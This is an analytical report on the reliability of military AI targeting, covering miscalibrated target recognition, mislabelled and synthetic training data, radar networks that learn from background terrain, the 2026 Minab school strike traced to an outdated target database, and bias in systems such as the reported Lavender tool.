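In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, described a trial of an experimental target-recognition program. According to Defense One, the program first searched for a single surface-to-surface missile in data from a sensor that viewed the ground at an angle. It then had to find multiple missiles in data from a different sensor, which viewed the ground from almost directly above. Simpson said the program was accurate "maybe about 25 percent of the time", although it reported 90% confidence. He blamed the training data rather than the algorithm.

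This is one officer's spoken summary, and he did not say how many images the trial used or what counted as accurate. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so his account doesn't show how much each contributed. Shaya's experiment makes the angle a plausible cause, but the tasks were different, so the closeness of 26% to Simpson's 25% is a coincidence.

The trial is still a clear example of poor calibration. An operator who trusted a 90% confidence score would expect about 90 of every 100 such detections to be real, but at the accuracy Simpson described, only about 25 would be.

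For example, the simplified launcher detector in the discussion of coding errors uses a fixed formula to turn a score into a probability, so a score of 2.2 becomes a probability of 0.9. Training adjusts the weights until, ideally, about nine in ten of the images that score 2.2 show launchers.

That match holds only for images like those in training. An ordinary lorry seen from above might produce the same score of 2.2 because its long cargo bed resembles a launcher's side. The formula would again give 0.9 because it doesn't measure how unfamiliar the image is.

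A confidence threshold gives little protection against errors like these. If the system hid every detection below 80%, the lorry would still appear. Developers could recalibrate the program with labelled overhead images so that it reported about 25% confidence instead of 90%. This would warn the operator, but it would not help the program find any more missiles. The developers would also need some of the overhead images that were missing from the training data.

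### Maven's published accuracy

According to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, while human analysts managed 84%. Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in adverse conditions, such as bad weather or poor visibility. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) repeats these figures.

The overall figure of 60% is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the images came from bad conditions. Suppose Maven was right on 30% of those images. If they made up 20% of the total, it must have been right on 67.5% of the rest. If they made up half, it must have been right on 90% of the rest, which would make it much more useful on a clear day.

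The comparison with people is also incomplete. The published figures don't include analysts' accuracy in bad conditions, such as fog, which can hide a tank from people too. They also don't include how well analysts perform with Maven's help, although the Army uses Maven to assist analysts. A program that finds 60% of objects in seconds might still help an analyst who would otherwise have no time to view most of the images.

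These figures are at least two years old, and Maven's models have probably changed since. The 2026 figures that Harper and Terrill report do not cover accuracy.

### Wrong labels

People make mistakes when they label training images, too. If analysts who are right 84% of the time labelled a set of images, about one label in six would be wrong. Labellers may do better, because they can spend longer on each image and discuss it with each other.

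The damage from labelling mistakes depends on whether they follow a pattern. If tired labellers occasionally click the wrong button, the errors are scattered, and a model trained on enough examples may still learn the right distinction. If they consistently label a certain type of fuel lorry as a launcher, the model will learn to do the same. Labels that describe people can reflect the labellers' prejudices in the same way, which can lead the model to make more errors for some groups than for others.

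Wrong labels in the test set can even make developers choose the worse model. Suppose each image either shows a launcher or does not, and 10% of the test labels are wrong. A model that has learned the labellers' mistakes and agrees with every label would score 100%, though it is right only 90% of the time. It would beat a model that classified every image correctly, which would score 90%.

Model B is actually right 95% of the time, and its mistakes are independent of the labellers'. It agrees with a label when both are right or both are wrong, so it scores (0.95 × 0.90) + (0.05 × 0.10), or 86%. The developers would probably choose Model A.

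Military labels are especially hard to check because the labeller may have no evidence except the image. Nobody can inspect a vehicle behind enemy lines to confirm what it is.

### Synthetic data that misses real detail

Developers can avoid the labelling problem by using synthetic data, meaning artificial images that they often generate from real ones. They know what they put in each image, so the labels should be right, and they can make as many images of launchers in snow as they want.

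However, a simulated image contains only the details somebody built into it. A real launcher may be muddy, dented or half covered by a net. If the simulated launchers are all clean, the model may rely on a sharp edge that mud would hide. The simulator might also draw unnaturally smooth shadows around the vehicles it inserts, and the model may learn to rely on those shadows. A test on more images from the same simulator would not expose either problem.

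Engineers call the resulting drop in performance the simulation-to-real gap. DSIAC's *A New Take on Modeling Simulation for Improved Autonomy* describes it in autonomous vehicles, which learn to make decisions in a simulation and then meet unfamiliar situations in the real world. (DSIAC is the Defense Systems Information Analysis Center, a Pentagon information service.)

Simulations can get even a vehicle's outline wrong, and a full simulated image has to reproduce much more than that. In *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) used vehicle outlines that other researchers had calculated from three-dimensional computer models, and noted that some did not completely match the vehicles in the actual radar images.

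Synthetic data can still be useful. A good computer model of a missile could supply the overhead view that the Air Force program lacked. But developers would have to test the program on real overhead images to find out whether the synthetic data had helped.

### Learning the background instead of the object

Another way to get reliable labels is to park a known vehicle in a field and photograph it. The images are real, but a model trained on them can learn to identify the vehicle by the field around it.

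In a popular story, an army trained a neural network to find tanks among trees. The network did perfectly on the test photographs but failed in the field. The photographs with tanks had been taken on cloudy days and those without on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

The story is plausible but poorly documented. People who tell it disagree about which army was involved, when it happened, and whether the clue was the weather, the time of day or the photographic film. They rarely name the researchers or cite a paper with the images and results, so nobody can check it.

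Much better evidence comes from MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition), a public collection of radar images from the 1990s. The images show ten types of military vehicle on flat grassland and were taken with synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which can image the ground through cloud and at night. Each one shows a vehicle in the centre, the dark radar shadow behind it, and the reflections from the surrounding ground, which radar engineers call clutter.

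Modern networks correctly identify about 99% of MSTAR's vehicles. To test how much this accuracy depends on the vehicle itself, Shaya blanked out the central 96 × 96 pixels of each 128 × 128 image in both training and testing, leaving only a frame of grass 16 pixels wide. The network still identified the right vehicle 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing.

A model can identify a vehicle from the grass around it because the grass differs slightly between vehicle types, and the same differences appear in the training and test images. Li and colleagues explain that the height, density and wetness of vegetation affect how it reflects radar. They also found that the ratio of the vehicle's brightness to the ground's varied between vehicle types but was similar in the training and test images of the same type.

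The network could do well without this clue, scoring 98.5% when Shaya trained it on only the central part of the image. But a network trained on whole images can come to depend on the grass. Shaya cites an earlier experiment in which Belloni and colleagues removed the ground from the test images of an already trained network, and its accuracy fell from 98% to 33%.

Li and colleagues measured this dependence with the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings fairly among its players. Here the players are the vehicle, the shadow and the clutter, and the winnings are the score the network gives to the correct answer. To find the clutter's share, the method adds the clutter to every combination of the other two regions and takes a weighted average of how much the score rises.

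Suppose the clutter adds 3 points on its own, 4 when the vehicle is already present, 3 when the shadow is, and 4 when both are. The method weights the first and last cases by one third each and the other two by one sixth each. The clutter's contribution is therefore (3 ÷ 3) + (4 ÷ 6) + (3 ÷ 6) + (4 ÷ 3), or 3.5 points. If the whole image scores 12 points more than a blank one, the clutter accounts for 29% of that difference.

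In the eight real networks that Li and colleagues examined, dependence on clutter ranged from 27% to 50%. Anyone choosing among them by test accuracy would have picked the network that depended most on clutter, because it scored highest, at 98.2%.

The team then varied the brightness of the ground at random, so that it no longer matched the vehicle type. The networks relied less on the ground, but the larger ones still used its texture.

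All of MSTAR's images come from grassland, so it cannot be used to test how a network performs on other terrain. ATRNet-STAR covers five scenes, so Shaya could train a network on two simple ones and test it on three cluttered ones: a factory, an urban area and woodland.

| What the network saw | Accuracy in training scenes | Accuracy in new scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Background only | 75.6% | 6.9% |
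| Central square with the vehicle | 94.7% | 30.8% |

In the new scenes, blanking out most of the background raised accuracy by 8 points, so the background had been leading the network to wrong answers.

But the background outside the square explains only a small part of the failure. Without it, accuracy still fell from 94.7% to 30.8%. Some of that fall may come from ground still visible inside the square, which was 80 pixels wide. A typical vehicle fitted in a box 45 pixels wide, so it filled only about a third of the square. The radar reflections from the vehicles may also have differed between scenes, so a model could still be unreliable even if a developer removed all the background.

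### Known and unknown data problems

Holland Michel (2021) argues in *Known Unknowns*, a report for UNIDIR, that armed forces will never know about all the weaknesses they would need to plan for. Autonomous systems need data that is complete, relevant, accurate and similar to the data their developers used, and war makes such data hard to collect. Some failures are therefore "known unknowns", meaning that users can be sure the system will fail at some point but cannot predict how.

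*UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a companion summary by Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021), lists the most common data problems as incomplete data, low-quality data, incorrect or false data, and differences between development and deployment data. These problems can affect both training and operational data.

Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* illustrates why testing matters. If tests reveal that a targeting camera mistakes trees for civilians, soldiers know to watch for that error. But if an infrared sensor misidentifies a cluster of hot radiators as people, and tests never revealed that error, soldiers will have no reason to doubt the reading until after the shooting.

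In the invented example above, developers could discover the model's weakness in snow in advance. They could compare the conditions in their training images with those of the planned deployment, notice the lack of snow, and measure the model's accuracy in it. A commander could then keep the system out of snow. Data audits and monitoring during use can uncover more such gaps, but developers can test for radiators only after someone has thought of them or come across them by chance.

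Many of the failures described here were partly foreseeable, although Holland Michel called the failure modes of autonomous systems "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable" in a UNIDIR press release. Shaya notes that researchers warned about MSTAR's backgrounds in 2004 and 2005. Specialists knew about the problem, but a buyer who saw only a score of 99% would not have known. Specialists could not have predicted exactly which vehicle a network would misidentify, but they could have predicted that it would do badly on different ground.

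The distinction also affects who is responsible for harm. Spazian and colleagues point out that it may be impossible to hold people responsible for a technical failure they could not specifically have anticipated. But all autonomous systems fail, so people can anticipate that some harm will occur. According to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, Holland Michel therefore wants criteria for separating known unknowns from "unknown unknowns". Such criteria would be most useful if they also covered problems that a developer could easily have found but never looked for.

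### Are combat data and larger models solving the problem?

One reply is that these faults belong to an earlier period, when developers had to rely on staged photographs and small models. The war in Ukraine now provides images of real vehicles under mud, smoke and camouflage. Large pretrained models should also need fewer military examples, because they learn from a broad collection of images before developers adapt them to a particular task.

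Combat images address some of the faults, because they show how vehicles look in war. But they have not made automatic targeting reliable in Ukraine. Ihor Matviyuk's company, Aero Center, builds semi-autonomous drones and deploys them at the front. He told Military Times in March 2026 that automatic targeting captures less than half of targets because they are camouflaged, but that it works well in massive offensives, when targets are not camouflaged. He gave no test data, but he has little reason to understate what such technology can do.

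Combat data from Ukraine may be less useful elsewhere. If an armed force uses a model trained on images from small drones over Ukrainian fields on satellite images of a desert, the sensor, angle and landscape will all be different. The desert images may also show vehicles that rarely appear in the Ukrainian ones.

New data can make a model worse at recognising whatever the data leaves out. In Shaya's tests, networks correctly identified the vehicle in 22.4% of radar images taken 45° from the nearest training angle. Shaya then added training images from the test angle for all but a few vehicle types. Accuracy on those few fell to 9.0%, because the networks mistook most of them for the types they had seen at that angle. If combat data had the same effect, adding thousands of images of tanks but none of local buses could make a model more likely to mistake a bus for a tank.

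The evidence on pretraining is mixed. Li and colleagues found that pretraining on ordinary photographs raised one network's MSTAR accuracy from 55% to 98% and made it rely less on clutter. Even so, that network depended on clutter for half of its score.

Pretraining on radar images did not solve the problem either. SARATR-X learned from about 180,000 radar images by filling in hidden parts. With the vehicle blanked out, it still identified the vehicle in 79.2% of MSTAR images, compared with 73.3% for a network pretrained on photographs, so it was better at using the background. In ATRNet-STAR's new scenes, it was right 16.8% of the time, compared with 22.8% for the other network. Shaya suggested that filling in hidden parts of radar images teaches a model a lot about ground texture, but did not test this.

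The ATRNet-STAR paper ranks the two models in the opposite order, with 19.5% for SARATR-X and 16.5% for the same type of network as Shaya's. The order therefore seems to depend on how researchers train the models, but both do badly in either comparison. The best published result that Shaya cites for networks using this kind of radar image is 33.6%.

These results do not rule out a better model. Shaya's paper is a single-author preprint that covers one radar model and one training method. Its collection of 180,000 images is also small compared with those used to train the largest models on ordinary photographs, so the results don't show how a model trained on far more images would perform. A developer who claims to have solved the problem could support the claim by reporting accuracy in scenes and at angles absent from training, and the model's score when the vehicle is blanked out.

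## What happens when a targeting system works from outdated data?

A targeting system that works from outdated data can recommend an attack on a place that stopped being a military site years ago. The software may run as designed, and the missile may land where the crew aimed it.

The clearest case of outdated targeting data is the US strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war. Most of the public evidence about the strike comes from officials who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg about an internal Pentagon inquiry. The problem is older than AI. In 1999 the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, partly because US databases still listed the embassy at an old address.

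### From naval compound to school

Years before the strike, US intelligence classified the Minab site as a facility of the naval arm of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC). The school stood on land that had been part of the compound.

Commercial satellite images indicate that by 2017 builders had finished walls and entrances separating the school from the base, according to a Bloomberg investigation in the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground.

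In 2019 an American analyst examining possible targets in Iran noticed the changes and wrote a remark about them in a digital intelligence tool. The tool wasn't linked to the database the United States uses to develop targets, and the information never reached commanders. Analysts reviewed the building several more times over the following years, but nobody corrected the database. Bloomberg reported this in June in *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike*, published in the Los Angeles Times.

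In late February 2026 the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming air assault on Iran, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Negotiations had collapsed shortly before, leaving planners only days to assess and approve the targets, according to The New Indian Express. US Central Command (Centcom), which runs US operations in the Middle East, put the navy of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) high on its target list.

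Staff entered the Minab site into the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main decision-support system for targeting, under its old classification. The site was among the recommended targets for the first day. In earlier conflicts staff had spent hours preparing target lists, but people involved in the inquiry told Bloomberg that Maven did much of the work in several minutes. Two Tomahawk cruise missiles then struck the school and its grounds. Weapons analysts identified the missile from fragments, and Iran has no Tomahawks, as Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* points out.

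The New York Times reported that targeting officials were using imagery nobody had updated for seven years, which would date it to about 2019. The walls and the playground were already there by then, but NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* reports that the imagery did not show the school. The imagery may therefore have been older than seven years. If it wasn't, the school was in the picture and nobody recognised it, so a newer photograph might not have helped.

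### How many people died

Estimates of the death toll range from just over 150 to nearly 200. The most detailed comes from Minab's general prosecutor, who gave a final figure of 156 in early April, according to *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026). That figure covers 120 pupils (73 boys and 47 girls), 26 teachers, seven parents, the school bus driver, a technician from a nearby clinic, and the unborn baby of one of the teachers.

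*Pentagon delays standard intelligence review into Minab school massacre* (2026), from Iran's state broadcaster Press TV, puts the death toll at 168. The OECD's *AI-Assisted Targeting by Project Maven Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* (2026), a machine-written entry in an incident database, gave a toll of more than 175 two weeks after the strike. In June, Bloomberg reported nearly 200 deaths, and in September more than 150, but its figure for children barely changed, from an estimated 120 to at least 123. The number of children killed is therefore much more certain than the total.

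### Why the target database was out of date

The database that still listed the school as a naval facility is called the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB). It dates from the 1980s, and people update much of it by hand. In 2020 GAO, the congressional auditor that investigated the Patriot failure, found that MIDB had "long-standing deficiencies" and could not meet current needs.

MIDB is still the authoritative source. Bloomberg reviewed a non-public Pentagon targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, which describes MIDB as the national database for all target lists and all no-strike lists. One wrong entry can therefore keep a school among the possible targets and off the no-strike list. Maven can show only the no-strike zones that someone has recorded.

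The Pentagon plans to replace MIDB with MARS, the Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System, which will automate more of the updating. Both systems are now in use, and the full changeover is years behind schedule. At least two other systems in which analysts write remarks about imagery have historically not been connected to the official database. To correct a record, someone has to notice a change and then make sure it reaches MIDB. An analyst noticed the change at Minab in 2019, but nobody made sure it reached the database.

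Manual records also become outdated because analysts focus on the countries that matter most at the time. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that in the mid-2010s some targeting data for Syria was 10 or 20 years old, and that staff worked double shifts and weekends to update it. When relations with North Korea deteriorated in 2017, the intelligence agencies set out to update several thousand targets there, and the critical ones alone took more than a year.

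Errors can build up quickly. Suppose, as an invented example, that 1% of listed sites change their use each year and analysts recheck each site once every ten years. The record for a changed site then stays wrong for five years on average, so at any moment about 5% of the records are wrong, or 50 in a list of 1,000. Checking every site once a year would reduce that to about 5 records, but analysts would have ten times as much work.

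The calculation assumes that every check ends with a corrected record. At Minab, a check did not lead to a correction, so more frequent checks might have made no difference. MARS could have prevented the error only if it had received the analyst's remark from the other tool.

### Why so many reviewers missed it

Before a US crew launches a weapon, the target passes through a sequence the military calls the kill chain. Intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeting officers, lawyers and commanders all traditionally take part. It seems implausible that so many people could overlook a school.

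Reviewers who each checked the site independently would be very unlikely to all miss the school. Suppose each of five reviewers had an 80% chance of noticing it. The chance that all five would miss it is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. But if all five rely on the same outdated database entry, they will all approve the site, and adding a sixth reviewer who relies on it would not help. The New Indian Express, drawing on Bloomberg's account, reports that confidence in the site's military classification stayed high throughout.

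Centcom's target vetting procedure could have broken this dependence. In vetting, officials re-examine the intelligence behind a target, including new imagery and any disagreement about what the site is. Such a disagreement had been on file since 2019, but in the wrong system. Under the doctrine, vetting is an "optional process", but a former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that omitting it for the opening day of a campaign would be "unthinkable". Bloomberg reported that Centcom did vet targets before the war. It is still unclear whether the Minab site was among them and, if it was, why the vetters saw nothing wrong.

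### Cuts to civilian-harm staff

The Pentagon once had specialists who looked for civilians near a target. After a drone strike in Kabul killed 10 civilians in August 2021, the Biden administration built up civilian-harm teams, and in 2022 it launched a formal strategy. Allam (2026) reports in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* that the strategy called for real-time mapping of civilians before an attack and that the Trump administration ended the programme in 2025.

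Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the civilian protection teams by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20 people, according to the Los Angeles Times. Centcom's team went from ten people to one. Turse (2026), in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, adds that the Pentagon scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the remaining work.

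No civilian-harm specialist reviewed the Minab site. Officials attributed this partly to the cuts and partly to a decision to keep the group out of planning. Such reviews had become routine, though they were never required.

The officials acknowledged that a review might not have saved the school. A specialist who maps a neighbourhood asks who lives, works and studies there, and so has a reason to look beyond the target record. But even the old team of ten would have had about 100 sites each to examine within days. They would probably have had to choose which sites to look at closely, and might not have put a supposed naval base first.

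### The dispute over AI's part

Early reports blamed AI, and the OECD entry claims that Maven's algorithmic recommendations contributed to the attack. Within three weeks, Semafor published the opposite view in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). Albergotti's sources, former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, blamed the thousands of people who gather intelligence and build target lists for failing to recognise changes in satellite images or to record public information about the school. Albergotti also pointed out that military AI mostly helps find unknown or moving targets, whereas planners had probably selected this compound long in advance.

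In Bloomberg's September investigation, officials directly involved in the inquiry agreed that the intelligence was out of date. But they also said that some Centcom personnel had relied too much on the AI in Maven and had expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why they expected this.

Palantir replied that supplying accurate data and spotting flaws in the intelligence were not its job, and said nothing showed that its software had failed. Two people familiar with its contracts told Bloomberg that the government is primarily responsible for the quality of the data. They added that users often come to understand such tools in ways that differ from the contract.

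These accounts can be reconciled. Semafor's sources explain how the school got on the list, and Bloomberg's explain why some of the people who should have removed it did not look harder. Palantir may also be right that its software did what the contract required. If the contract did not require Maven to check for outdated intelligence, Maven could work as specified without checking, and staff who assumed it was checking would be less likely to do so themselves.

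On this evidence, the strike began with a fault in operational data, which went uncorrected partly because people misunderstood the software. Nobody has published evidence of a coding error. The Pentagon may have made a requirements error if it needed a system that checked its own inputs but never asked for one.

The role of Maven's algorithms in choosing the school is harder to determine. The New Indian Express cites a Washington Post report that the AI in Maven was generating and ranking targets during the campaign, but stresses that nothing published shows an AI system independently decided to attack a school. Bloomberg said the site "emerged" as a recommended target, which could mean that either a planner or an algorithm recommended it. If an algorithm ranked the targets, the false label would probably have moved the school up the list, because Centcom wanted to target IRGC naval sites.

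Bloomberg's sources deserve more weight than Semafor's on what the inquiry found, because they took part in it and spoke six months later. But they are anonymous and said they could not share everything.

### The unreleased inquiry and the changes so far

Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands Centcom, ordered the inquiry in March and appointed an Air Force general from outside the command. The general's findings went to Centcom for review in April, according to Bloomberg's June report in the Los Angeles Times. The Jerusalem Post, citing CNN, reported in July that a separate intelligence review also ran late (*Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*).

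In October, Hegseth's advisers told Pentagon staff that the report would not be released until after the midterm elections on 3 November at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. It appears not to have been released by early December 2026. A House defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it. That deadline may have little effect while the Pentagon maintains that the inquiry is still going on, though officials say it has been almost complete for months.

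United Nations investigators concluded that US forces had not taken every feasible step to confirm that they were attacking a military site, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility for the strike.

Some changes have come without the report. Palantir built a function into Maven that rechecks the underlying intelligence for inconsistencies and for anything that would disqualify a target. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg it had already caught some anomalies but did not say how many. The revised targeting doctrine has an updated section on limiting civilian injuries and positively identifying targets, which the Joint Staff called a "key update". The doctrine came out only about two months after the strike, so work on it may well have begun before the strike.

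There is little public evidence that Centcom itself has changed. Cooper told Congress that the command was working to improve how it limits civilian harm, and in October it held a symposium on the subject with technical experts and some foreign allies. Neither shows whether vetting is now required or whether the civilian-harm team has more than one member.

### Would an automated check have found the school?

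Albergotti argues that AI would be unlikely to make this error. Comparing old and new satellite images, or just searching the internet, could have revealed the school, which Reuters found in a list of Iranian businesses. Some targeting experts told Bloomberg they would like software to check every target against public sources such as Google Maps and refer any mismatch to a person. In June, the Pentagon introduced a similar project that uses AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks.

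The argument is strong for Minab because the school had operated openly for years, the evidence was public, and software can search for 1,000 places in the time a person needs to search for a few. Image comparison software already existed, but Albergotti's sources said that reviewers normally used it only after noticing an anomaly.

The argument is weaker when applied to errors in general, because it starts from a case where everyone now knows what to look for. The usefulness of a software check also depends partly on the base rate, which here is the share of proposed targets that are really civilian sites. Suppose that share is 10 in 1,000. The software flags 9 of the 10, but also 5% of the 990 genuine targets, perhaps because a base has a clinic or a mosque. Reviewers receive about 59 flags, and only about 15% of them are correct.

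Fifty-nine sites are far easier to examine than 1,000, so the check would still be useful. But reviewers who find that most flags are false may start to dismiss them, especially if they have only days to finish the review. The software would also miss one civilian site in ten, and staff might assume that every site without a flag is safe to strike.

In the Minab case, a human analyst had already detected the change in 2019, so detection was not the only problem. An automated warning would have been just as useless if it had gone into a tool that commanders never saw. If Palantir's new function reads only the intelligence already inside Maven, it would have missed the analyst's remark, which was recorded elsewhere.

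### Does AI lower or raise targeting error overall?

People made serious targeting mistakes long before Maven, and software might prevent some of them. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022) used thousands of incidents in Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria, Somalia and Yemen to identify how civilians were harmed. In one, a pilot linked information about a threat to the wrong location and attacked civilians and friendly forces. A program that compared the two locations might have warned the pilot. The review identifies problems that AI could address, but does not measure whether AI has reduced them.

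A more accurate system can still do more harm in total. If AI halved the chance of error in each strike but allowed three times as many strikes, errors would rise by 50%. Albergotti, who doubts that AI was at fault in Minab, makes the same point about volume.

A detector can also increase harm when it works correctly. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near Barisha, in Syria. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), citing a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, recounts that Maven detected a vehicle human observers had missed and that the ground commander called in an attack on it. A survivor named Barakat, who lost an arm, said the passengers were farm workers on their way home. Two of his friends died. The US military rejected his claim. If he is right, the people who interpreted Maven's correct detection were wrong about who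 was in the vehicle.

Shabibi's study for Airwars, a group that records civilian harm, was published on 18 November 2026 and is the most direct attempt so far to compare harm before and after Maven. Manson reports that Maven reached a base in Somalia in December 2017. Airwars has records of alleged US strikes in Somalia since 2007, so Shabibi compared the two years before Maven arrived with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the results, and the last row below adds a simple division.

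| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. The additional strikes therefore account for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher rate per strike for the other 19.

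The evidence that individual strikes became more dangerous is weak. The shares in the table correspond to roughly 9 of 64 strikes and at least 31 of 153. If the underlying risk had not changed, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in four.

Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". The administration loosened rules that had required near certainty that the target was present and that civilians would be safe, and it let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes there. These decisions could explain the whole increase without any contribution from AI.

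The forces in Somalia may not have used Maven much. Lawfare reports that the special operators there found the early software useless and disconnected it. If it stayed disconnected for most of the two years, we can learn almost nothing about Maven's effect from the comparison. Manson found that in new terrain with uncertain conditions, the first models correctly detected fewer than 30% of objects, and at times fewer than 10%, which may be why the operators disconnected the software. Somalia should have been easier for the models than most places, since developers had first trained them on drone footage from there.

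Shabibi acknowledges these limits. The number of strikes that used Maven is classified, and he calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions. His main claim, stated in the subtitle of *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, is that no evidence shows Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The figures support that claim, but they do not show that AI caused the rise in deaths, as readers may infer from the title. They also do not support Palantir's statement to Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians.

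The US military is best placed to settle the matter, because it could compare strikes that used AI with similar strikes, under the same rules, that did not. But it may not have the records. In February 2024 Centcom's chief technology officer said publicly that Maven had helped identify the targets of strikes in Iraq. The Pentagon later admitted that those strikes had killed one civilian, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. When asked about AI's part in the strikes, Centcom said it "did not know", according to The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026).

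## How do human biases get built into military AI?

Human biases enter a military AI system through choices people make before anyone uses it. People decide what the system should predict, which measurable signs will stand in for it, whose data to collect and how to label that data. They also decide how high a score must be before the system reports a match. Any of these choices can make errors fall more heavily on one group, such as young men, children or wheelchair users.

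*Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* (2025), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), gives the most developed definition of bias in military AI. Under this definition, a system is biased if it is unintentionally inclined towards or against certain people in a way that is "systemic and unfair". "Systemic" means that the harm reflects inequalities in society rather than isolated accidents. This is close to what earlier sections called social bias.

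*Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2024) reports that governments have argued at the United Nations about whether bias is always bad, partly because the word also has the neutral, statistical meaning described earlier.

SIPRI traces unfair bias to three sources:

- Society. If the web holds more pictures of dark-skinned terrorists than of white ones, a model trained on those pictures may treat dark skin as a sign of danger.
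- Development. Programmers might decide that raised arms mean surrender, without asking how people surrender in the country where the system will operate.
- Use. The share of people with disabilities can rise from about 16% in peacetime to as much as 30% during a conflict, so data from before a war may soon describe the wrong population.

SIPRI based this account on published research, five interviews and a workshop in which 15 experts discussed hypothetical cases. The account explains how bias could arise in a targeting system but does not measure how often this happens.

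### The Lavender reports and the Israeli denial

+972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), a joint investigation with the news site Local Call, gives the most detailed public account of these choices in a real targeting system. It describes Lavender, which the Israeli military reportedly used in Gaza, and relies on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war.

According to these officers, Lavender rated almost every resident of Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants. At its peak it marked 37,000 people. Intelligence staff checked several hundred of the marked people by hand and judged the system right about 90% of the time. About two weeks into the war, the army let officers act on Lavender's results without examining the underlying evidence. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to confirm that the target was male.

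The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denied this in a statement to the Guardian, saying it uses no AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one. It described the "system" as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people eligible for attack. The IDF's directives require analysts to examine each target independently.

Part of the denial is hard to reconcile with an Israeli officer's public remarks. Human Rights Watch (2024) reports that in February 2023 the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, presented a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists". He said the military had first used it in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch believes this was Lavender or a tool built on the same technology.

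The 37,000 names, the error rate and the 20-second checks come from the unnamed officers, and the presentation does not confirm them. Fortune (2024) could not verify the officers' claims, and RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that nobody can fully verify them unless the IDF opens its systems to inspection. The IDF and the officers could both be correct if the IDF's directives require a careful examination that some officers skipped.

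The officers' accounts are not fully consistent either. One said the mass bombing of junior militants happened only in the first week or two of the war. If so, the army approved automatic use of the list at about the time it stopped the attacks the list was for. Another officer said the army added everyone Lavender had marked to its home-tracking software a few weeks later.

### Choosing what to predict

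No sensor can measure whether a person is a lawful target. In a war against an armed group without uniforms, this depends mostly on what the person does, such as fighting or performing a military function. Developers therefore choose a proxy, an indirect sign that their data does contain.

A book by Unit 8200's commander describes a "target machine" similar to Lavender. The book suggests identifying militants by signs such as belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. Each sign may be more common among militants than among other people in peacetime, but in war civilians also flee their homes and lose, lend or replace their phones.

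Suppose, using invented figures, that 1,000 militants live among 50,000 civilians, and that 60% of the militants and 5% of the civilians change phones often. About 19% of the people with this habit are then militants (600 of 3,100). After war breaks out, the shares who change phones often rise to 90% of militants and 50% of civilians, so only about 3% of the people with the habit are militants (900 of 25,900). A model trained before the war would still treat the habit as a strong clue that someone is a militant.

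Other proxies fail for particular groups. Bruun and Bo, writing for the Red Cross's law and policy blog, note that migrant workers may rely on prepaid phones, which a system might treat as a sign of enemy status. In some places, groups of young men carry rifles to hunt or celebrate. SIPRI adds that a system could interpret a disabled person's shouting or failure to respond as hostile.

Deleting a sensitive characteristic from the data may not remove its influence. If most members of an ethnic minority live in two districts, for example, a model can use the district instead. Developers would have to compare error rates between groups to detect this, which requires the information they deleted.

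### Whose data and which labels

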